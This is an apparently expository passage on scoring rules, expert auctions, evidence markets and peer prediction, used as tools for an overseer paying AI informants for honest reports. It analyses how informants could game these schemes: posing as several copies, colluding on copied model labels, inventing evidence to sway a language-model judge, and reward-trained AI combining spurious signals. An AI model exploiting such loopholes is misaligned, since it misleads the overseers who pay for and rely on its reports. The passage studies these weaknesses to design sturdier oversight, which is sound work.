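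The log score cannot satisfy a cap on each payment, because its penalties have no limit. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) cap the average payment instead and look for the rule that does best in the worst case when the overseer knows only a range of things the informant might learn. If the informant can keep drawing yes-or-no samples, such as by trying the release on one machine after another, the log score gives the best incentive among smooth rules in the limit of many possible samples. The quadratic score is best in a different limit, where each new piece of evidence moves the forecast very little. The case for the log score is therefore stronger when the informant can keep investigating than when it has a single test to run.

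Suppose a report forecasts n outcomes under a single cap, and the informant's research settles each one with probability 1/n. If the overseer averages the scores, the incentive to do the research shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Li and colleagues show that the incentive stays roughly constant if the informant can choose, after its research, which forecast the overseer will score.

To set any of these rules, the overseer must know something about what the research costs or how informative it is. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023) studies an overseer that knows neither and adjusts the scoring rule over repeated rounds. If each extra level of effort yields less new information than the last, the overseer can find rules that induce each of K effort levels, to precision ε, in a number of rounds that grows as K · log(1/ε). An overseer can run many such rounds during training,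 but not under a one-off contract.

### Informants that avoid risk

An informant that dislikes risk may misreport even under a proper scoring rule. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and faces a quadratic score out of 100. An honest report scores 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25, while a report of 50% scores 75 either way. A cautious enough analyst will report 50%. Under a market scoring rule, the safe choice is to repeat the opening forecast, so a cautious informant will report a forecast closer to the overseer's than its own belief is.

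An informant with a limited budget for losses may also stop short of reporting its full belief. If it can lose at most 1 bit times b, believes 90% and faces an opening forecast of 70%, it can move the forecast only to 85%. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) shows that with two outcomes, such an informant moves the forecast straight towards its belief, as far as its budget allows. With three or more outcomes, no smooth scoring rule guarantees this, and informants with different beliefs can make the same report. The paper proposes a modified rule under which informants deposit their budgets in advance.

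Liu and Saona also ask how much a risk-averse informant will spend on research when every payment has to lie between 0 and 1. In their main example, the prior is 50%, the research moves it to 75% or 25%, and the informant receives 1 for predicting the outcome correctly. A risk-neutral informant will pay up to 0.25 for the research. An informant that values a coin toss between 0 and 1 at only 0.415 will pay up to 0.263, because the research also reduces its risk. As risk aversion grows without limit, the most the informant will pay falls to zero.

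The best rule for a risk-averse informant still has its turning point at the opening forecast, and its payments depend only on that forecast and the degree of risk aversion. For the release, an informant as cautious as the one in the example would run a test costing up to 0.229 of the cap, compared with 0.190 for a risk-neutral one. So moderate caution need not make fact-finding more expensive, as long as the overseer knows how cautious the informant is. If it doesn't know, it needs a rule that is proper at every level of caution, and Liu and Saona prove that such a rule, with fixed money payments, can reveal at most which outcome the informant thinks more likely. To get an exact probability, the overseer can pay in lottery tickets, with the score setting the informant's chance of winning a fixed prize. These corrections matter mainly for people and firms, since standard training methods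 push a model towards the highest average reward.

### Hiring an expert whose costs are unknown

If the overseer doesn't know what the test costs, it can let experts compete for the contract. *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (Braverman and Oshri, 2018) proposes an auction that reveals the cheapest expert. The overseer announces a scoring rule whose expected payment equals the information's value to the overseer. Each expert bids a fee for the right to work under that rule, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

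Suppose a bit is worth $1,000 to the overseer, which makes the test worth $275. One expert can run it for $100 and another for $150, so they can afford fees of up to $175 and $125. Each expert's best strategy is to bid honestly, whatever the others bid, so the first wins and pays the second's bid of $125. The first expert earns $275 in scores on average and keeps $50 after its costs. The overseer gets information worth $275 for a net $150, a gain of $125. It would have gained the same by employing the second expert directly and paying only that expert's costs. Braverman and Oshri prove that this holds in general.

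The overseer doesn't have to value every bit equally. Braverman and Oshri mention a company that wants to know whether an aircraft engine is broken. The company will repair the engine whether the chance of a fault is 80% or 90%, but the difference between a 10% and a 20% chance matters a lot. Wang and Yu explain that any decision problem defines a proper scoring rule, in which the payment equals what the decision-maker gains by acting on the forecast. The auction works with either this kind of rule or the log score.

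The auction hires only one expert, and it also assumes that experts can bear losses. A forecaster who is 90% sure of an event expects to make $100 from a contract that pays $1,000 if it happens and costs $8,000 if it doesn't. Raising those amounts to $889,000 and $8,000,000 leaves the expected profit at $100, but few forecasters could cover the loss. The overseer cannot cap large payments, because honest reporting would then no longer be the best strategy. If the bidders are copies of one AI model, their costs should be nearly the same, and competition would leave the overseer with almost all the gain. But copies might also find it easier than strangers to coordinate on low bids, so the overseer should set a minimum fee.

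### An informant with a stake in the release

The rules so far assume that the informant cares only about its payment. Suppose instead it is a contractor who earns $600 if the release goes ahead. The overseer starts with a 70% forecast of a crash, pays the informant $1,000 per bit, and ships if the informant's forecast is below 50%. The customer also tries the new version on a spare machine, so everyone learns whether it crashes even if the overseer holds back the release.

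The test comes back bad. If the contractor honestly reports 90%, it expects a payment of $168 and the overseer holds the release. If it reports just under 50%, it expects to lose $363 on the forecast but gains $600 from the release. The contractor lies because the net $237 is more than the $168 it expects from honesty.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) solves this by deducting from the informant's payment whatever it gains from the overseer's decision. The overseer deducts $600 whenever it ships, so the contractor now expects to lose $363 by lying and to earn $168 by being honest. Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal for such an informant is a proper score minus the informant's gain from the decision. The overseer doesn't have to reveal its threshold in advance, because the deduction depends only on its final decision.

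The deduction can discourage the informant from reporting, because a contractor who expects the overseer to ship anyway would rather say nothing and keep the $600. The overseer can avoid this by paying $600 whenever it holds the release, instead of deducting $600 whenever it ships. The incentives for honesty are the same, but the overseer bears the cost. When the stakes are large, it may be cheaper to find an informant with less to gain or lose from the decision.

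The overseer also has to know how large the stake is. If it knows each of the informant's benefits only to within δ, the informant can gain at most 2δ by lying. That limit falls to δ if the overseer estimates every benefit the same way, for example by always taking the bottom of the range. The temptation to lie is strongest near the overseer's threshold, where a wrong decision does the overseer little harm. These limits help less if an AI system has picked up a preference for one decision during training, because the overseer may have no idea how large δ is.

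Boutilier assumes, as this example does, that the overseer sees the outcome whatever it decides. Without the spare machine, a held release never runs, so the overseer cannot score the forecast that led it to hold. It would have to run a random sample of held releases anyway, or find a way to pay for forecasts without seeing outcomes.

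## Dividing payment when several informants know overlapping things

An overseer may ask several informants the same question, and what they know will often overlap. A market scoring rule pays each informant for improving on the previous forecast, so each one's payment depends on the order in which they report.

### Order effects

Suppose informants A and B both know the result of the private test, and the overseer starts with a forecast of 70%. If A reports first, it earns 0.275 bits on average. B can then only repeat A's forecast, so it earns nothing, even if it ran the same test at the same cost.

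Facts that are useful only in combination have the opposite effect. In the earlier example with two modules, A might know which module is faulty and B which one the customer runs. If A discloses its fact first, the forecast stays at 50% and A earns nothing. B's disclosure then makes the forecast certain, so B earns the whole bit.

B can do this only because A stated its fact. If informants report only probabilities, A reports 50% whatever it knows, B learns nothing, and the forecast stays at 50%. Conitzer uses a similar puzzle in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* to show that a market can fail even when its participants jointly know the answer. A small imbalance fixes this because if the customer is 51% likely to run one particular module, A moves the forecast to 51% or 49%, and B can infer which module is faulty. But A earns only 0.0003 bits for this. If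 A can report again later, it has a strong reason to move the forecast the wrong way, let B become certain of the wrong answer, and then collect the payment for correcting it.

### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, work out when informants report early and when they hold back. Let V(A) be the expected score of the best forecast that someone can make from information A. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has more of the other:

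V(A′, B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A, B) − V(A),

where A′ is any part of A, including none of it. They are complements if the inequality runs the other way. Under the log score, each side is a conditional mutual information. Two copies of a test result are therefore substitutes, and the two module facts are complements. In the strong version of the definition, a "part" of A can also be a vague or partly random hint about it, because an informant might choose to release only that.

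The main results concern a market in which informants can report several times and can infer what the others know from their forecasts. If their information consists of strict, strong substitutes, then in every equilibrium each informant reveals everything before the next newcomer gets a turn. If it consists of strict, strong complements, they all wait as long as they can to reveal it.

If A reports, then B, then A again, their combined payment is fixed at the value of everything they know, so A gains whatever B loses. When their pieces of information are substitutes, an early report by A lowers the value of what B can add, so A does better to report early. When they are complements, an early report raises that value, so A does better to say nothing until B has finished.

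Real informants may hold both kinds of information. Suppose A and B both have the test result, and each also has half of the module puzzle for another release. A should report the test result at once and keep its half of the puzzle until B has no more chances to report. Limiting each informant to one report doesn't help if they can choose when to make it. Chen and Waggoner find the same rushing and waiting in a model of question-and-answer forums where each participant posts a single answer. They also show that an overseer can't always find a scoring rule that turns a given set of facts into substitutes. A simpler remedy is to collect sealed reports of the facts themselves, and only then work out what each was worth.

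### Averaging over every order

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide what a group earns together, given what each subgroup could have earned alone. Conitzer applies it to forecasting. The value v(C) of a group C is the score of the forecast that its members' pooled facts support, minus the score of the opening forecast. One standard division, the Shapley value, pays each informant its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the n informants could have reported:

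payment to i = (1/n!) · Σ over orders [ v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i) ].

In both examples, each informant comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the total. The table lists average payments, in bits, under this rule and other rules that Conitzer considers.

| Payment rule | A and B both hold the test result | A and B each hold one module fact |
|---|---|---|
| Score each report alone against the opening forecast | 0.275 and 0.275 | 0 and 0 |
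| Pay in order, A first | 0.275 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Shapley division | 0.137 and 0.137 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Pay what the final forecast would lose without the report | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

If the overseer scores each report alone, it pays twice for the same test and nothing for the module facts. Under the last rule, which Conitzer calls the pivotal mechanism, it pays nothing for a test that two informants ran, and it pays two bits for one bit of information. Only payment in order and Shapley division always make the total payment equal to what the overseer learned.

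One advantage of the pivotal mechanism is that honest reporting remains the best strategy even for an informant that knows what the others will say, provided the others are honest. Under Shapley division, honesty is best only on average, and only for an informant that doesn't know the others' facts. An informant that knew those facts would want to add them to its own report.

Shapley division also requires a forecast for every possible group of informants because, as Conitzer proves, the forecasts of different groups can follow almost any pattern. Ten informants would require 1,024 forecasts, which a language model could produce but a person probably could not.

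### One informant posing as two

Shapley division rewards informants for making copies of themselves. Suppose A and B both hold the test result, and A enters the scheme under two names. Whichever name comes first in an order receives the whole payment, and each of the three comes first in a third of the orders, so A collects two thirds of the total. A's average payment rises from 0.137 to 0.183 bits and B's falls to 0.092, although the overseer has learned nothing more. With k names, A would collect k/(k + 1) of the total. For an AI system, adding a name may require only running another copy.

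Paying informants in a fixed order avoids this, because A's second name would only repeat the first one's forecast and earn nothing. Fortnow and Sami prove that under their modified rule for informants with limited budgets, splitting one trade between several identities also never raises the profit. But if the overseer draws the order at random to be fair, each extra name gives A another chance to come first, and A again expects two thirds.

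Under the pivotal mechanism, this kind of copying reduces an informant's pay because each copy makes the other redundant, but splitting facts across names can increase it. An informant that knows both module facts earns one bit if it reports them under one name and two bits if it reports each under a separate name.

To use Shapley division, an overseer therefore has to know who is behind each report. It can divide the payment between operators instead of between names, though this fails if one operator can register as several companies.

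### What a truthful rule cannot reward

Even with known identities, rewarding marginal contributions involves a tradeoff. Vitali and Pinson (2025), in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, explain it using a 2008 result by Nicolas Lambert and colleagues about sellers who submit forecasts. A payment rule is called normal if an improvement in one seller's score never raises another seller's payment. Under the assumptions of that result, any rule that is both truthful and normal must be separable, meaning that each payment is a sum of terms that each depend on a single seller's score.

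A marginal contribution isn't separable, because it depends on how one forecast combines with the others. A scheme that pays for it must give up truthfulness or normality. An overseer has little reason to insist on normality, because when two facts are complements, one informant's better report ought to make the other's more valuable.

If the payments must also add up to a fixed sum and treat all sellers alike, only one form remains. Each of N sellers receives

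(1/N) · (1 + its own score − the average score of the others).

Vitali and Pinson tested this rule in a simulated market for forecasts of Belgian offshore wind power, with nine forecasting models as sellers. The sellers' pay did not match their contributions. One model had a large weight in the combined forecast but ranked eighth in total pay. Another earned almost as much as the best-paid seller, although its weight was low for most of the year at two of the three quantile levels forecast. Within each month, the highest and lowest payments differed by only 1% to 3%, which leaves sellers little incentive to improve their forecasts.

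They also suggest a design in which the client pays for the improvement over its own baseline forecast and divides the payment among the informants using Shapley values. The client could then save money by exaggerating how good its baseline was, so they recommend audits. If the overseer records its baseline before the reports arrive, an auditor can check the claimed baseline against that record.

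### What forecasts hide

Applying any of these rules requires knowing which facts the informants share, and that can't be determined from their forecasts. Suppose the overseer forecasts a 70% chance of a crash and two informants each report 90%. If both saw the same test, the right forecast is 90%. If they ran independent tests on different machines, the second result raises the odds by the same factor as the first, and the right forecast is 97%.

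*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models each expert's evidence as small pieces, some of which other experts also hold. A forecast reveals only the sum of these pieces. If the expert also gives a rationale, meaning an explanation of the evidence behind the forecast, a reader can see the individual pieces and separate the new ones from those earlier experts already reported.

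In their model, any two experts share a fraction ρ of their evidence. Take the average shift in log odds that one expert's evidence produces as the unit. Without rationales, t experts together produce a shift of

t / (1 + (t − 1)ρ),

which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ at one half, ten experts reach 1.8 and no number of experts can exceed 2. If the shared half is the same for everyone, an error in it appears in all ten forecasts, and averaging doesn't remove it. With rationales, the reader can count the shared half once and add the ten private halves, which gives 5.5.

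The benefit of rationales is smaller if later experts have less and less to add. In the least favourable version of the model, five experts reach 1.9 with rationales and 1.7 without, and both figures approach 2 as more experts report. Forecasts alone are enough if the experts' information overlaps completely or not at all.

Writing a rationale takes effort, so the overseer has to pay for it. Conitzer had already sketched a market that separates people who know facts from forecasters who are good at turning facts into probabilities. It pays the people who know facts by how much those facts improve the forecasters' predictions. Srinivasan and colleagues have experts report in turn to a supervisor, who updates a forecast after each report and earns the forecast's log score. Each expert earns the amount by which their report improves the forecast.

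This payment alone doesn't produce rationales, because a forecast without one influences the supervisor just as much and takes less work. The supervisor therefore has to commit in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium then exists in which experts report both their forecasts and rationales honestly. The commitment may be hard to keep, since a supervisor paid for accuracy has an incentive to use a good forecast even without a rationale. In training, the overseer can enforce the commitment by deleting reports that lack rationales before the supervisor model reads them.

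### Evidence markets

Refusing bare forecasts also shuts out informants who draw a better conclusion from evidence that everyone has. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, accept forecasts, evidence or both, and pay for each. They start from the logarithmic market scoring rule but replace its fixed parameter b with one that falls as evidence accumulates, which they call liquidity and write as β. If R is the total quality of the evidence submitted so far, an informant that moves the forecast from q_old to q_new and the quality from R_old to R_new receives

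β(R_new) · log q_new(ω) − β(R_old) · log q_old(ω)

when outcome ω happens. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so lowering β raises the payment. If the informant reports its true belief, its expected payment splits into two parts:

β(R_old) · KL(q_new ‖ q_old) + [β(R_old) − β(R_new)] · H(q_new).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the left-hand part is the usual reward for improving the forecast. H is the entropy (remaining uncertainty) of the new forecast, and the right-hand part is the reward for evidence.

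Suppose the overseer opens the release market at 70% with β at 1, and the record of a bad test result lowers β to 0.8. An informant that reports 90% and submits the record expects 0.168 bits for the forecast and 0.094 for the evidence. An informant that prefers not to bet can submit the record and leave the forecast at 70%. It can't lose, because it receives 0.103 bits if the release crashes and 0.347 if it doesn't. If the forecast already stood at 99%, the same record would earn about a tenth as much on average. *Markets That Explain Themselves*, an essay from Gensyn, the company behind the proposal, presents this as an advantage because the market pays most for evidence when the forecast is most uncertain.

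If the opening forecast gives each of n outcomes equal probability, the overseer pays at most β(R_0) · log n, the same limit as in a market without evidence. Payments for evidence count toward that limit, so later forecasts earn less. After β falls from 1 to 0.8, a forecast based on another equally informative test earns 20% less. If the overseer set β just high enough to cover the cost of such a test, the payment may now be too small.

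Hossain and colleagues also describe an equivalent market in which informants buy and sell shares in each outcome. Risk-neutral informants have the same incentives in both versions, but in the share market evidence moves the price even if nobody trades. In the release case, lowering β from 1 to 0.8 would raise the forecast from 70% to 74%, even if the evidence suggested that the release was safe, and somebody would have to trade to correct it.

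### Letting the evidence decide

An evidence market can also handle questions that no future event will settle, such as which language model is best at reviewing contracts. In Gensyn's example, a litigator submits a clause that one model misreads and another gets right. The litigator earns money for the clause without betting on either model.

Each piece of evidence supports or refutes each alternative. Once the market has collected K pieces, it computes the share θ_i that supports alternative i and draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ_i/τ). A lower temperature τ makes the draw favor better-supported alternatives more strongly. If one model answers 80% of the questions correctly and another 60%, the better one wins 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 55% of the time at a temperature of 1.

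The randomness protects the market from informants who withhold evidence to influence the result. Hossain and colleagues prove that an informant with m pieces can change the alternatives' winning probabilities by a total of at most m/(τK). They use this to limit how much the informant can gain by withholding evidence, and the limit shrinks as τ rises. The guarantee is stronger when a future event settles the question, because submitting all the evidence and the true forecast is then strictly the best choice, whatever others do.

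The limit is loose for questions that the evidence decides. With two alternatives, a temperature of 1 and an informant that holds a tenth of the evidence, the formula allows a gain of 0.71β(R_0) nats, more than the 0.69β(R_0) that the whole market can pay out. Actual gains may be far smaller. Raising the temperature to 10 lowers the limit to 0.04β(R_0) but makes the draw almost a coin toss. Hossain and colleagues reply that the draw only has to set the payments, because anyone can read the answer directly from the collected evidence.

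The quality of that answer depends on the evidence collected. The proofs assume that informants already hold their evidence, without spending money or effort to get it, and that they may withhold it but not tamper with it. An AI system that can write a thousand test questions chooses how much evidence it holds, and could submit mostly questions that favour one model. The proofs also cover only one informant's decision on a single visit, so they don't rule out that an informant might wait for someone else to disclose a complementary fact. When two informants hold the same evidence, only the first to submit it earns anything.

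### Evidence the overseer could have produced itself

An evidence market depends on the function that measures the quality of submissions. For questions with a future outcome, Hossain and colleagues suggest asking a language-model judge for its forecast before and after it reads a submission. The submission's quality is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. They expect a competent judge to ignore evidence that is irrelevant, false or already in the record.

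A summary of the overseer's own logs contains only information the overseer could work out itself. But if the judge has not analysed the logs, the summary moves the judge's forecast from 50% to 70% and counts for 0.119 bits of quality. To avoid paying for this, the overseer has to give the judge the same inputs and budget as the overseer's baseline solver before the market opens.

For comparisons between models, the suggested score for a question is the number of models that fail it divided by the number that pass, or zero if none pass. With four models, a question that only one can answer scores 3, whether it comes from a lawyer's confidential files or from a language model told to write difficult clauses. An overseer with access to the four models could have written and run many such questions itself. It should therefore do so within its budget, put the results in the record first, and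 give credit only for failures that its own questions missed. Filtering out duplicates isn't enough, because that only compares a submission with questions already in the record.

The judge-based measure also needs to discount changes in the judge's forecast that carry no information. Divergence is never negative, so even random changes count as quality. If the forecast swings between 65% and 75% each time the judge reads something new, eight empty submissions add up to as much quality as the private test. An informant could also submit a fact that moves the judge from 70% to 30%, then another that moves it back. The two facts would count for 0.98 bits if submitted separately but nothing if submitted together, whereas the proofs assume that quality depends only on which evidence the market holds. Averaging several runs of the judge reduces the noise but doesn't remove the gain from splitting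 submissions.

Invented evidence is harder to discount. Hossain and colleagues rely on the judge's general knowledge to catch false claims, but that knowledge is little help in checking a private test on a customer's machine. A made-up good result moves the judge's estimate from 70% to 30% and counts for 0.49 bits of quality. An informant that submits it without changing the market's forecast can't lose money, whatever happens to the release. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't penalise bad submissions, and suggest requiring a deposit.

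When the outcome will be known, the overseer can instead pay for the improvement in the judge's score, as Srinivasan and colleagues do with their supervisor. This payment can be negative. If the judge's initial forecast of 70% is correct, an informant who invents the good result loses 0.49 bits on average, and random swings in the judge's forecast also lose the informant money on average.

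## Paying for labels when no answer key exists

An overseer can score a forecast only if the outcome becomes known, and for many questions it never does. For example, someone training a content filter may need thousands of comments labelled as toxic or harmless, and nobody has the right answers. In peer prediction, the overseer pays each informant for such labels by comparing them with other informants' labels.

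### Predicting a peer's label

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. The overseer turns each informant's label into a forecast of a peer's label, then pays the informant by scoring that forecast against the peer's actual label with a proper scoring rule. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes their scheme as the first to make honesty a strict equilibrium without any verification, meaning that an informant who expects the others to be honest does strictly worse by lying.

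Suppose half of all comments are toxic, and informants who read carefully are right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently of one another. Two such informants agree on 68% of comments, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. When one of them says "toxic", the overseer records a 68% forecast that the other will say the same. The forecast's log score averages −0.627 nats if the label is honest and −0.898 if it is false.

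The overseer has to know the 68% in advance, which is often unrealistic. A worse problem is that two informants who label everything "toxic" without reading it earn −0.386 each, more than honest informants do. Experiments on whether people exploit this have had mixed results. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites several in which participants answered truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

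### Subtracting chance agreement

Both problems become manageable if each informant answers many similar questions. The overseer pays a bonus when two informants agree on the same question and charges a penalty when their labels for different questions match. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, write the average payment over N questions as

(1/N) · Σ_i 1[a_i = b_i] − (1/(N(N − 1))) · Σ_{i≠j} 1[a_i = b_j],

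where a_i and b_i are the two informants' labels for question i, and 1[…] is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one hospital labels four scans benign, benign, malignant, malignant, and another labels them benign, benign, malignant, benign. They agree on three of the four scans, so each earns a bonus of 0.75. Of the twelve pairs of labels for different scans, five match, so each receives a penalty of 0.417. Each hospital is left with 0.333. If both had called every scan benign, the bonus and the penalty would both be 1, and they would earn nothing. The questions have to look alike beforehand and reach each informant in random order, or informants could coordinate by position.

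With two labels, the overseer only has to know that honest informants tend to agree, but with more labels, paying for agreement alone can reward vagueness. If two graders score essays from one to five, a one from the first makes both a one and a two more likely from the second. The graders can then earn more if both report "one" whenever they think an essay deserves a one or a two.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, fix this with a scheme called correlated agreement. For each pair of labels it uses the difference

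Δ(a, b) = Pr[a, b] − Pr[a] · Pr[b],

which is positive when the two labels occur together on the same question more often than chance would produce. Any pair with a positive Δ counts as agreement, so a one and a two now match without anyone having to shade a grade. Honest informants earn the sum of the positive entries of Δ on average. No joint strategy earns more, and an informant who ignores the questions earns zero whatever its peer does.

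Plain agreement requires every pair of different labels to be negatively correlated. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from online courses, covering 104 grading questions, and found that this held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Under correlated agreement, though, an informant loses nothing by using one word for both "ape" and "monkey" if the two are correlated with all the same labels.

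The overseer can estimate the signs of Δ from the reports. It splits the questions in half and scores each half with signs estimated from the other. The number of questions needed for a given precision grows no faster than the cube of the number of labels.

### Cheap signals

All of these schemes pay for agreement beyond chance, whatever its source. Suppose a language model labels comments correctly 70% of the time. Two diligent informants who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of comments. Chance agreement is 50%, so they earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per comment. Two informants who copy the same model output always agree, so they earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. A diligent informant whose peer copies the model earns only 0.12. The model's output takes little effort to get, and many informants share it.

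Gao and colleagues prove that better scoring of the reports alone can't solve this. They consider schemes that need no prior knowledge of how the labels are distributed and work for any group of three or more. Suppose such a scheme pays more for careful essay grades than for counts of grammatical errors. In another setting, the statistical patterns of the two kinds of report could be swapped. Because payments depend only on the reports, the scheme would then pay more for counting errors. If careful grading takes effort and counting errors takes none, even equal payments favour counting.

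Gao and colleagues propose checking some labels against trusted ones and paying a flat fee for the rest. Suppose trusted labels are always right, the overseer scores each checked label against them by bonus minus penalty, and reading a comment costs an informant 0.01. A diligent informant earns 0.30 on a checked comment and a copier earns 0.20, so reading is worthwhile once the overseer checks more than 10% of comments. If the overseer paid the peer score for unchecked labels instead of a flat fee, it would have to check 79% before informants earned more by all being diligent than by all copying. Gao and colleagues show that, for every scheme of this kind they knew of, peer prediction requires at least as many checks as the flat fee.

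An overseer without trusted labels can pay only for what careful work adds to low-effort signals, as Kong and Schoenebeck do with their essay graders. Their scheme assumes that informants with more expertise know what those with less would say. For example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa, and someone who knows that it is Maine usually knows that others guess Florida. The scheme therefore asks informants for their own answer and for the answers that less careful informants would give. An overseer worried about copied model output can skip the second request, because it can generate those answers by running a language model itself.

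### Conditioning on the overseer's own labels

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) build a scheme on this idea in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The problem they address is already common. They cite a study in which up to 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarising task.

1. The overseer has its own model label the questions, or a sample of them, and groups the questions by that label.
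2. Within each group, it estimates Δ for every pair of labels. Pairs with a positive Δ count as agreement.
3. For each question an informant answered, it picks a random peer who answered the same question and adds 1 if their labels agree.
4. It then picks another question from the same group that the peer answered, and subtracts 1 if the informant's label for the first question agrees with the peer's label for the second.
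5. It averages these scores within each group and weights each group by its share of the questions.

The penalty questions are the important change. Informants who copy the model give matching labels on every comment it labeled toxic, which earns the bonus. But their labels also match across any two different comments it labeled toxic, so the penalty cancels the bonus.

Among the comments in the example that the overseer's model labels "toxic", a diligent informant calls 62% toxic. Two diligent informants still agree on 68% of these comments, but their labels for two different comments now match 0.62² + 0.38² = 52.9% of the time, so they earn 0.68 − 0.529 = 0.151. The comments labelled "harmless" give the same result. Conditioning on the model's labels removes the part of the informants' agreement that those labels already explain.

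The next table shows how much depends on which labels the overseer holds. It assumes that both copiers submit the same output, which is right 70% of the time, and that each label the overseer conditions on is also right 70% of the time.

| What the overseer conditions on | Two diligent informants | A copier paired with a diligent informant | Two copiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.500 |
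| The output that the copiers submit | 0.151 | 0 | 0 |
| Another sample from the same model, which matches that output 90% of the time | 0.151 | 0.024 | 0.180 |
| A different model, with independent mistakes | 0.151 | 0.101 | 0.487 |

If the overseer conditions on the wrong model, copying is nearly as profitable as before. Copying remains more profitable than diligence even if the overseer conditions on a second sample from the right model. If the copiers each draw their own sample instead of sharing one, they earn 0.080.

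### What the scheme assumes

The scheme's strongest guarantee is that honest reporting is close to the best strategy, even when informants can combine their own judgement with a copied label in any way. It requires two assumptions. First, a copied label must add almost no information about the truth once the overseer knows its own model's label. Second, given both the truth and that model's label, two informants' copied labels must be almost independent.

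The margin that counts as "close" can be large. With two possible labels and deviations of only 0.01 from each assumption, the theorem's upper bound on the gain from cheating is 0.28, nearly twice what diligent informants earn in the example. The actual gain may be far smaller.

A weaker assumption is enough to rule out simple cheating, in which an informant reports its own judgement on some questions and copies the model or answers at random on the rest. It requires that, after conditioning, two diligent informants agree beyond chance more than two copiers do, and more than a copier and a diligent informant do. The last two rows of the table do not meet this requirement.

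Zhang and colleagues also give a counterexample to show what can go wrong when copied labels stay correlated after conditioning. Each informant reports 0 only if its own judgement and a copied label are both 0. In one version, this raises the bonus-minus-penalty score from 0.28 to 0.32. As printed, the example violates their own model's assumption that an informant's judgement and its copied label are related only through the truth.

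In a similar example, the weaker assumption holds but honesty still isn't the best strategy. Suppose 5% of comments contain a hashtag, which is unrelated to toxicity or to the overseer's model labels. Two informants read every comment carefully but also say "toxic" whenever they see a hashtag. They earn 0.169 each, more than the 0.151 for honesty, although reporting hashtags alone would earn only 0.095. Zhang and colleagues consider combining signals this way unrealistic for human workers, but training that rewards an AI system for this score could produce it without anyone planning it.

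### Tests with human labellers

Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme on two sets of human labels. One had 3,459 social media comments, each judged by five workers for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The other had 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, with preferences rated by two ordinary labellers and two experts. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open ones, all old by current standards.

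The researchers replaced some labellers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of all labellers copied a language model, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label. The researchers then measured each scheme by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real labeller scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, which would be 0.5 if scores were random.

When the cheaters copied GPT-4, conditioning raised the AUC on the preference data from 0.70 to 0.85. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, ordinary correlated agreement had an AUC of 0.43 or less, so it ranked cheaters above real labellers, while the conditioned scheme's tenth-percentile AUC was 0.77. On the toxicity labels, conditioning raised the AUC only from 0.89 to 0.91. On the preference data, when the cheaters copied any of the other four models, an older statistical method that estimates each labeller's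 error rates did about as well as conditioning or better. For copiers of the small model Phi, the older method reached 0.97 and conditioning reached 0.93. The main advantage of conditioning was that it seldom failed badly, whatever the mix of cheaters.

Having the overseer's model label a sample of half the questions was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in every case except GPT-3.5 copiers on the hatefulness labels. Where human and model labels differed clearly, a 20% sample could be enough.

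However, the two strong assumptions generally failed. Labels that Zhang and colleagues sampled independently from one model stayed correlated after they conditioned on a third sample from it. The weaker assumption held almost everywhere when the overseer used the same model as the cheaters, with one exception. On the preference data, two GPT-4 samples shared more after conditioning than two human labellers did, 0.256 against 0.225. (Their measure is twice the bonus-minus-penalty score.)

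This exception is the same case in which conditioning raised the AUC to 0.85. It probably arose because at most a fifth of the labellers copied GPT-4, so most copiers had a human as their peer. If everyone had copied GPT-4, they would have earned more than honest humans.

### Informants trained on similar data

When the informants are AI systems, the overseer should plan for widespread copying as the normal case. Two systems trained on similar data can give the same unconsidered answer without communicating, and a group of informants may all be copies of one model.

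Their mistakes will then coincide too. Suppose two copies of a stronger model are right 80% of the time, like the diligent informants, but always make the same mistakes. If the overseer conditions on a weaker model with independent mistakes, the copies earn 0.471 each, over three times what the diligent informants earn. The scheme doesn't distinguish agreement on the right answer from agreement on a shared mistake. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that if language models greatly surpass people, the agreement that remains between human labels after conditioning may reflect shared human errors.

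The overseer should therefore condition on the strongest model it has, preferably a copy of the informants' own model without access to their private sources. One label per question isn't enough, because it only partly shows how likely the model is to output each label. The overseer can draw many samples and group the questions by the share of "toxic" labels. Once it knows that share exactly, separate samples from the model are independent, so copiers who each draw their own earn nothing. Copiers who share one output still earn something on questions where the model's labels vary between samples.

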